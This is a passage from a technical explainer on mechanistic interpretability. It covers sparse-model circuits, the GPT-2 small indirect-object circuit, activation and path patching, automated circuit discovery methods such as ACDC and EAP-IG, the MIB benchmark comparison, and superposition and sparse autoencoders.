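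They are even more cautious about the set-or-string circuit. They believe a head in layer 4 first copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type, such as `set()`. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that token and copies the type to the last position. They chose all three because the circuits looked simple, so those for the remaining 17 tasks may well be messier. Each of the three took about a day to interpret.

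### How far the pruning results can be trusted

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on general text. Gao and colleagues measure size mainly by the number of edges, which exaggerates the difference somewhat because every chosen neuron in a dense model has a nonzero weight to every chosen channel. For example, 10 neurons that read from 10 channels have 100 edges.

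They also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit's nodes, a tiny fraction of the model. Performance on the task collapsed, so the nodes are necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on short stories. It counted nodes rather than edges and still found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. The advantage of sparse models therefore does not come only from counting edges.

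He also found that pruning can produce circuits the model doesn't use. He invented a nonsense task in which a sentence with a male name should continue with "is" and one with a female name with "when". Pruning should have found no circuit for this task, but it found one of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

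In the circuit for "he" and "she", pruning had removed the query and key. The original head attended strongly to the name, while the pruned head attended to every token equally and relied on values that were large only at names. Like the head without a key in the string example, it gets short prompts right but misses part of what the model does.

In a third task, the model had to predict "him" or "her" after sentences with two names. Drori pruned only on sentences about two people of opposite genders, where a circuit can succeed by using the wrong name and reversing the answer. He repeated the pruning from 100 random starting points. Many of the resulting circuits failed completely on sentences about two people of the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those right.

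Drori mostly replaced activations with zero rather than their average because this gave smaller circuits, and he says that averages might have given more faithful ones. His results therefore don't refute the string-closing circuit, which has a working query and key and passed checks outside its task. But they mean that a small circuit with a low loss isn't enough evidence by itself.

### Cost, and the link to ordinary models

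Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Modern processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but scattered zeros prevent them from doing so. Gao and colleagues could not scale past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect to train frontier models this way. Even if sparse models needed less computation, circuits for complex behaviour would be very large at this level of detail.

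They therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side, along with small maps at each layer, called bridges, that translate activations from one model to the other. The bridges have to be accurate enough that a run can start in one model and finish in the other.

In one test, researchers gave a four-layer dense model a double-quoted string. In the sparse model, they changed the quote-type channel to the value it has for a single quote, then translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model end the line `return True` with a colon, as if the line were `while True`. The probability of a colon also rose, but less.

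These tests show that a direction in the dense model has roughly the same effect as a channel in the sparse one. But they don't identify which of the dense model's components write or read that direction, so they don't reveal its circuit. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### Can individual weights be understood?

The string circuit does not explain what the rest of a sparse model's weights do, including the 32 edges outside it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines weights one at a time, without choosing a task first.

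Researchers set a single MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read these passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. One guess was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a guess, they kept the weight at zero except where the function says it matters. Let $L_0$ be the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where the function $f$ applies. Then

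$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}.$$

Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only at the positions where the function applies lowers the loss to 2.001. The recovery is 0.9, the fraction of the increase that was undone. The inverse is the same fraction when the weight is restored at all the other positions instead, which should help very little. If the loss is then 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. A weight counted as interpretable if its recovery was at least 0.75 and its inverse at most 0.25. The function also had to apply to no more than half of all positions, because a function that always applies would undo the whole increase without explaining anything about the weight.

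They then tested each function on text that had not been used to write it. The strictest measure, which they call robust, required a weight to do reliably well on average across ten new samples.

| Model | Interpretable on one new sample | Robust across ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori, same design | 9.0% | 1.5% |
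| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights only. The difference between sparse and dense models is clear, particularly for Drori's two models, which share a design. The exact rates are less certain, because they changed by up to about 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the functions, although the order of the models stayed the same. Even in the best model, about 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of those weights may have a clear role that a function of a few nearby tokens can't express.

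The form of the description matters for one weight in the string-closing circuit, which lowers the chance of a closing mark while the string is still open. A function that could use only the current token scored −0.98 at best, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the function could also use tokens up to eight positions back.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also looked at two neurons from this circuit. They describe one as responding to double quotes and the other to single quotes, whereas Gao and colleagues describe one that responds to both marks and another that distinguishes between them. The two accounts may refer to different models or different neurons, so one can't be taken as confirmation of the other. The method also shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

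### Finding the indirect object in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit from an ordinary dense model is one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022. In the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one can get "Mary" by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues argue that groups of attention heads carry out these steps. They found the heads with path patching, a method that changes what one head passes on to another, and worked backwards from the logits, opposite to the order in which the model runs.

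The circuit detects the repeated name by two routes. In the first, duplicate token heads in layers 0 and 3 attend from the second "John" to the first "John" and record the first one's position. The second route reaches the same result in two steps. Previous token heads in layers 2 and 4 copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went". Induction heads in layers 5 and 6 then attend from the second "John" to "went", because the key at "went" now contains a match for "John".

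Induction heads normally raise the logit of the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which here would be "went". In this circuit, later heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues tested this by altering the position information in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads. This lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering the next group of heads directly. Changing which name appeared twice, but not where, lowered it less than 8% as much. They did not find out how the output encodes the position.

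The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (S stands for the subject, "John") act next, at the last position, "to". They attend mainly to the second "John" and copy the information that the earlier heads wrote there. They reduce the logit of "John" indirectly, by changing the queries of the heads in the next stage so that those heads attend less to "John".

Their output contains two signals, one for where the repeated name first appeared and one for which name it is. Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking the heads' output from altered sentences and inserting it into a run on the original. For example, in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name is still "John", but its first occurrence is where "Mary" used to be. If $P$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, and $T$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1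 for the other name in the sentence, the logit difference is roughly

$$2.31\,P + 0.99\,T .$$

| Position signal | Name signal | Measured logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Original | Unrelated name | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Original | Other name | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Swapped | Original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Swapped | Unrelated name | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Swapped | Other name | −3.16 | −3.30 |

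The position signal has the larger effect, and the model's prediction follows it when the two signals conflict. In the fourth row, the model predicts "John" even though the name signal still marks "John" as the repeated name. The position is probably relative, because the logit difference hardly changed when Wang and colleagues took the output from sentences with longer openings but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John".

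**Moving the other name.** Name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 attend from the last position to the names. Because of the inhibition, they attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy that name into the logits. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the stream at a name's position through each head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. For all three name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

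Two negative name movers, in layers 10 and 11, also attend to "Mary" but lower the logit for that name. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Eight backup name movers do little to raise the logit for "Mary" until the regular name movers are removed. Four of them behave much like the regular ones, while others attend to both names equally or favour "John". Removing the name movers also changes the negative heads, one of which starts to raise the logit for "Mary". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model might have learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

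The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 1.1% of the total if each head is counted separately at each position. On its own, the circuit reaches an average logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. The last column of the next table gives the circuit's logit difference after removing one whole group of heads.

| Group | Heads | Layers | Circuit without the group |
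|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | 0, 3 | 0.60 |
| Previous token | 2 | 2, 4 | 1.31 |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | 0.24 |
| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | 4.07 |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9–11 | no separate figure |

Removing the S-inhibition heads damages the circuit most, because every route from the repeated name to the name movers goes through them. Removing the name movers does less damage, even though they write the answer, because the backup heads replace much of their output.

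This circuit also led to a prediction about the full model. If the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tried passages that introduce John and Mary, add a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and then stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do on these passages.

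*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for GPT-2 small on this task, well below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. The gap would make sense if the lower figure counts only sentences where the model gives the right name a higher probability than every other token, not just a higher probability than the wrong name.

### What a reader can check in each circuit

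| | Closing a string | Finding the indirect object |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Sparse, trained to be readable | Ordinary dense model |
| Parts | Single neurons, channels and weights | Whole attention heads |
| MLP blocks | Two neurons with stated roles | No account of their role |
| Performance alone | Nearly perfect on the task | 87% of the logit difference |
| Averages for ablated parts | From general Python code | From similar sentences with three different names |

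The string circuit has nine weights and two possible opening tokens, so readers can check it almost by hand. They can follow each sign from the embedding to the logits and see whether the stated mechanism gives the right answer. Gao and colleagues released the weights and pruned circuits of their sparse models, and OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* is a runnable copy of the model that contains the bracket and set-or-string circuits. Anyone can therefore repeat the long-list test or try other inputs that the averaging step should get wrong.

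Each head in the indirect-object circuit contains almost 200,000 weights, too many for anyone to follow one by one. Labels such as "name mover" describe what a head did in particular tests. Readers can repeat those tests, because GPT-2 small and the researchers' code are public, but they can't rule out that a head also does something else. Most of the name movers, including the negative and backup ones, are also active on repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no indirect objects. The circuit also did badly on the hardest test of completeness, in which an algorithm searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently.

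The indirect-object circuit is evidence about a model trained only to predict text. The string circuit shows that a transformer can close strings with two neurons and one head when most of its weights must be zero, but a dense model has no such restriction and may spread the same work over many more parts. A circuit may not carry over even between dense models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that act directly on the logits, but some of them did not attend to either name.

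## Finding a pathway by changing activations

Wang and colleagues assigned roles to most heads in the indirect-object circuit by changing activations inside GPT-2 small and measuring the effect on the logits of the two names. Most methods for finding circuits work this way. They differ mainly in how much of the model they change at once and in whether they measure each effect or estimate it.

### Activation patching

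Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For the indirect-object task, the clean prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the corrupted prompt could have "Mary" in place of the second "John", so that the answer becomes "John". The method needs three kinds of run:

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
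2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. **Patched run.** Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one head at the last position, with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute their outputs from the new value.

Researchers repeat the third run for every activation they want to test. Suppose the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 after restoring one head. The usual score, given for example in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), is the share of the gap that the patch recovers:

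$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = 0.5 .$$

The head recovers half the gap. Restoring another head can recover the same half if the earlier of the two works by changing the later one, so the scores of all the heads can add up to more than 1. A score is negative when the restored activation pushes the model further towards the wrong name.

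### Restoring and spoiling

The patched run above is an example of denoising, which restores a clean activation in a corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the behaviour depends on the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a component C reads from two earlier components, A and B.

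| How C works | Restore A alone | Spoil A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs only one of them | The behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

Spoiling is therefore better at finding steps that depend on each other, and restoring is better at finding backups. Backups don't always hide a component completely. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backups made up for about 70% of what a disabled component had contributed, so disabling it still had a visible effect. The name movers in GPT-2 small are harder to detect because other heads make up for nearly all of the loss.

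A successful restoration is also weak evidence that a circuit is complete. In the invented "Nobel Peace Prize" example, researchers only need to restore the edge from "Nobel" to the attention head and the edge from "Peace" to the neuron. The clean signal then passes from the head to the neuron on its own, so researchers can miss the edge between them. If they instead spoil everything outside the circuit, they have to find that edge too, because it must stay clean.

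How a prompt is corrupted also affects the results. An early method added random noise to the clean prompt's embeddings, but with slightly less noise the model could still give the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different measures and kinds of corruption can lead to different conclusions, and recommended replacing words in the prompt instead of adding noise. It tested only restoration, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making narrow changes to the prompt when looking for components, because these show what each component responds to. For checking a finished circuit, they suggest a wide variety of changes.

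### Path patching

When researchers patch a head, everything that reads from it changes as well. Suppose corrupting head A's output lowers the logit difference by 2.0. A might itself write the answer to the residual stream, or it might only pass information to a later head B that writes the answer. Activation patching gives the same result in both cases. Path patching distinguishes them by changing only what A passes to one chosen receiver.

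Wang and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations of both.
2. Run the clean prompt with A's corrupted output, and hold every other head at its clean output. Record the activation that the receiver would have had.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, change only the receiver to the recorded activation, and measure the logit difference.

If the logit difference falls by 1.5 when B is the receiver and by 0.5 when the logits are the receiver, most of A's effect goes through B. In real models, the separate effects may not sum to the total effect. Holding the other heads fixed in the second step stops the change from travelling through them. Wang and colleagues didn't hold the MLP blocks fixed, so their edge from A to B also includes any route from A through an MLP block to B.

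To find a whole circuit, researchers usually start at the output. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) tests every head with the logits as the receiver, selects the heads with the largest effects, then tests which earlier heads affect those, and so on. *Observable Propagation* (2023) uses the same idea to test a longer chain. It passes the corrupted output of the first component to the second, passes the resulting change to the third, and continues to the end of the chain.

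*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) instead isolates a chain of whole layers at the position of a named entity. For a path through layers 4 and 8, it gives the clean embedding to layer 4 and the output of layer 4 to layer 8, and fills in the layers between them with activations from a run on a different entity. A search builds the path by jumping each time to the deepest layer that still leaves a valid path. The search finds one short path, but there can be others if the model stores the fact redundantly.

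### Removing edges one at a time

Path patching by hand requires a researcher to choose the next receiver at every stage. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) replaced these choices with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery):

1. Start with every edge in the graph, and choose a threshold.
2. Take the components in order from the output backwards.
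3. For each edge into a component, replace the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted run, and measure how much the output changes.
4. If the change is below the threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
5. Stop at the embeddings. The edges that remain clean are the circuit.

The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

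$$D = \sum_y p_y \log \frac{p_y}{q_y},$$

where $p$ gives the full model's probabilities and $q$ those of the reduced model. It is zero when the two agree on every token, and researchers can use it for any task because it doesn't require a chosen wrong answer.

ACDC needs one forward run per edge, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Almost all of them lead into attention heads, because each head has separate edges for its query, key and value. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, and each run takes longer in a larger model, so the total computing time rises quickly with model size.

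Some errors come from removing edges in sequence. If two edges are interchangeable, ACDC removes the first one it tests because the output doesn't change, then keeps the other because it is now essential. The resulting circuit works but leaves out the backup edge, and which edge it keeps depends on the order of testing. Small changes can also accumulate. With a threshold of 0.01, ACDC could remove 100 edges, each removal changing the output by 0.009, for a total change of about 0.9.

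The 2023 paper reports that ACDC recovers most of a circuit that people had found by hand. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes the stronger claim that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for the indirect-object task and others.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids the separate runs by using gradients. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt $x$, and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. The gradient $\nabla_v M(x)$ gives the rate at which the measure $M$ changes as the input to component $v$ changes. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ is the change in activation times this rate:

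$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v M(x) .$$

Researchers get the activations from two forward runs and the gradients for every component from one backward run. They then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. The same calculation works for smaller units, such as neurons and learned features.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which people had already found circuits. EAP recovered these circuits better on two of the three. But in a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates agreed only weakly with the effects measured by real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. The scores therefore seem more useful for ranking edges than for measuring their effects. Running ACDC on the smaller graph that EAP had selected gave better results than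 EAP alone, correcting some of the errors with little extra computation. Syed and colleagues also note that the hand-made circuits they used as the standard are imperfect.

**Averaging along a path.** EAP can miss an important edge when the effect of an activation has levelled off. Suppose the logit difference rises one for one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting it lowers the logit difference by 1. But the gradient at 3 is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

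Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with EAP-IG, which adds a technique called integrated gradients. It runs the model on mixtures of the two prompts' embeddings, $e$ and $e'$, and averages the gradients:

$$\Delta M \approx (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right).$$

If $m = 5$ and the neuron's activation moves evenly with the embeddings, the activations in the five runs are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −0.6. With 100 steps, the estimate would be −0.99. The average works because the slopes along the whole path determine the total change, just as average speed times duration gives distance. This reasoning is exact only in simple cases like this one. In a real model, the mixtures change every component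 together, but the score is for a single edge.

EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence. In the clean run, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so all its gradients are zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem by using gradients from the mixed runs.

Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as EAP. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. Circuits found by real patching were still sometimes better than both. Another version, EAP-IG-activations, mixes the outputs of the components instead of the embeddings, but the computation it needs also grows with the number of layers.

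**Relevance patching.** *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, 2025) still needs only two forward runs and one backward run, but it replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing an output among the things that produced it. One common rule uses a neuron's output divided by its input instead of the slope at that point. In the example above, this gives a coefficient of 1/3. Multiplying it by the change of −3 gives the correct answer, −1, but the match is exact only because the corrupted activation is 0.

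For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the indirect-object task, RelP's scores correlated with real patching at 0.956, compared with 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari chose this extreme case to illustrate the improvement. When the nodes were learned features, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows how to build the rules into the backward run so that researchers can use them with existing edge-scoring methods.

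### Learning which edges to keep

All these scores consider one edge at a time. Learned edge masks consider many together, in much the same way as Gao and colleagues pruned their sparse models. The switches $i_{uv}$ are now on edges instead of nodes, and they can take any value between 0 and 1 during training. The input to component $v$ becomes

$$\sum_u \big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \big).$$

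Here $z_u$ comes from the current run, and the corrupted activation $z'_u$ takes the place of an average. The optimiser adjusts the numbers to keep the output close to the full model's with as few edges as possible. Researchers then use each number to decide whether to keep or remove its edge.

The optimisation requires a whole training process, with a forward and a backward run at every step. It can account for backup components because it changes edges in combination. However, as Drori found for pruning, a circuit that performs the task may not be one the model uses.

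### Why position matters

The automated methods above usually treat an edge as the same edge at every position. A previous token head that matters only at the word after "John" is then part of the circuit everywhere. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, identified two errors that follow from this:

- **Cancellation.** An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another has a total of zero, so it appears useless.
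- **Overestimation.** An edge that scores 3 at each of ten positions has a total of 30, and so ranks above an edge that scores 20 at the one position where it matters.

They measured both in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the sample of prompts. For overestimation, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

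Position-aware edge attribution patching scores each edge separately at every position. It also scores transfers between positions, which EAP's formula doesn't cover. To score a transfer, it corrupts a head's key or value at one earlier position, or its query at the current one, and recalculates the attention weights and the head's output. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient.

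The tenth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another, so Haklay and colleagues divide the prompts into labelled spans, such as the subject of the sentence, and add up the scores within each span. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and applied these labels using a list of the tokens that most affected the model's answer. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-written labels. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so the method doesn't suit completely free text.

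When GPT-2 small had to complete a year later than the one in the prompt, position-aware circuits matched the behaviour of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this difference arises because an ordinary circuit must include each edge at every position, which is also a practical problem because many of those connections do nothing for the task. Position-aware circuits were also smaller for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and for a test of gender bias in Llama-3-8B.

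### Few-shot prompts in Gemma-2

Token positions can also be the nodes of a circuit. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied how Gemma-2 2B infers a task from examples in the prompt, such as a list of countries and their capitals followed by a country without its capital. An edge in their circuit is the flow of information from one position to another through all layers and heads. To remove an edge from A to B, they replaced A's keys and values with those from corrupted prompts, but only where B's queries used them. The corrupted prompts had random words in place of the examples' inputs and answers.

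They started with the simplest explanation, in which the model processes each example separately. Under this explanation, information goes from each input to its own answer, and then from all the answers and the final input to the last position. With only these edges, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three of the five tasks, but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capitals. It did much better when they restored edges between examples, from one input to the next and from one answer to the next. With ten examples, the circuits they chose explained at least 90% of the full model's performance on every task.

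They chose among possible circuits by their accuracy in the 2B model, so that figure alone could be somewhat optimistic. But the same circuits also reached 90% in the 9B and 27B models with ten examples. They used gradients to find the heads behind these edges. Most of the connections between examples were in the lower half of the model, and most of those to the last position were in the middle and upper layers.

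They also patched individual edges to find out what information each one carries. Replacing what the last position receives from the answers with information from other examples of the same task did not hurt performance, but using mismatched inputs and answers largely destroyed it. These edges therefore carry information about the task, not the particular words.

These circuits keep all of the processing within each position, including the MLP blocks, so they show where information goes but not how the model computes with it. Because the corrupted prompts keep the punctuation between inputs and answers, the circuits also don't explain how the model recognises that it is reading a list of examples.

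### Finding a circuit from the answers alone

*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) proposes that an answer token contains information about the circuit that would produce it. The method runs the model on "Paris" alone and "Rome" alone, and uses the difference between the two residual streams at the last layer as a direction. A component gets a high score if its outputs on a prompt about France and a prompt about Italy differ in that direction. Similar comparisons for queries, keys and values give scores for edges. The method needs no gradients or patching, but it still needs pairs of prompts.

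Saurez and colleagues' method performed slightly worse than EAP-IG in most tests on four models. Its edge scores cover only the last position and ignore normalisation. The method resembles direct logit attribution, but it takes the direction from the answer tokens' activations instead of the unembedding. Saurez and colleagues compare their circuits only with those of EAP and EAP-IG, so it isn't clear how much using the answer tokens' activations helps.

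### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same tasks and models. The tasks for circuits are indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. For each method they build circuits $C_k$ that contain a share $k$ of the model's edges, from 0.1% to 100%, and corrupt the rest. With $M(C_k)$, $M(N)$ and $M(\varnothing)$ for the logit differences of the circuit, the full model and an empty circuit, they compute

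$$f(C_k) = \frac{M(C_k) - M(\varnothing)}{M(N) - M(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk .$$

CMD stands for circuit-model distance, and 0 is best. A second score, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under $f$ itself, so it rewards circuits that favour the right answer even more strongly than the full model does. These are CMD scores for some of the methods:

| Method | Cost | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
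|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | One run per edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | Two forward runs, one backward | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | Five steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-activations | Five steps per layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Learned edge masks | A training process | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Random scores | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

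The missing scores are for models too large for the method, because exact patching took too long and the masks needed too much memory. Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG-inputs, the version that mixes embeddings, first on average. Its lead on CMD is narrow, with an average of 0.068 across all 11 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.075 for EAP and 0.095 for EAP-IG-activations. Its lead on CPR is clearer. Methods that keep or remove whole components did worse, because keeping a component also keeps all its outgoing edges. A method that makes no interventions and selects edges by the similarity between one component's output and the next one's input also did worse.

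Exact patching can perform worse than its approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for exact patching because it takes so much compute. They also point out that it measures the effect of each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands of edges together.

The performance of small circuits has little effect on CMD, because circuits with less than 2% of the edges cover only 2% of the range of $k$. A method whose circuits failed completely with up to 1% of the edges and matched the model with 2% or more would still score about 0.015. Researchers who want a circuit small enough to understand would need to look at the individual values of $f$.

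Later in 2025, three teams submitted eight more methods to a shared task on the benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team averaged the scores of the three EAP variants and a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. This gave the best CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small (2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs) and a slightly better CMD on the colour questions in Qwen (0.04).

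Another team recalculated the EAP-IG scores on many resamples of the prompts and discarded edges whose effect kept switching between positive and negative. The resulting circuits matched or slightly improved on the best CMD in several tests, but on the colour questions in Llama-3.1 they scored 0.45, which is worse than EAP's 0.09. Methods with similar scores can select different edges for the same task.

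The third team scored whole paths from the embeddings to the logits, which is closest to finding a complete pathway. Its method had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, among the best results. But its CMDs of 0.57 on the same task in Qwen and 0.54 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1 were not far from the random scores.

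## Neurons and learned features as the parts of a pathway

A search over edges can only find parts of the size the researcher chose when drawing the graph. Take the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. If the smallest unit is a whole MLP block, the search can show that some blocks matter, but not how they make later years more likely. Each of these blocks has 3,072 neurons, and Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, found some that lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later ones.

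An attention head can also be too coarse a unit, because a single head, such as a name mover in the indirect-object circuit, may have more than one function.

Single neurons are the obvious smaller unit, but for several years most researchers thought neurons were too hard to interpret, and they trained additional networks to find better units.

### Superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If many neurons are polysemantic, a circuit made of neurons is hard to interpret, because each node could mean several things.

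Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. On this account, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with five concepts stored in two neurons. If the five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, they are 72 degrees apart. A later layer detects a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and checking whether the result is above 0.31.

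| Features present | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 | Direction 5 | Features read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 | 1 and 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2 |

The scheme works when one feature is present at a time. When features 1 and 3 are present together, the later layer detects feature 2 instead of either one. Superposition is therefore useful only if most features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Researchers at Anthropic report in the Transformer Circuits Thread that small networks learn superposition in training when the useful features are sparse in the data.

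A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, features can be at right angles to each other without lining up with the neurons. If two such features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the network has no more features than neurons and the features don't interfere.

### Training a network to find features

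A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to reproduce the activations of a language model. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b .$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training usually minimises the error plus a penalty on active features,

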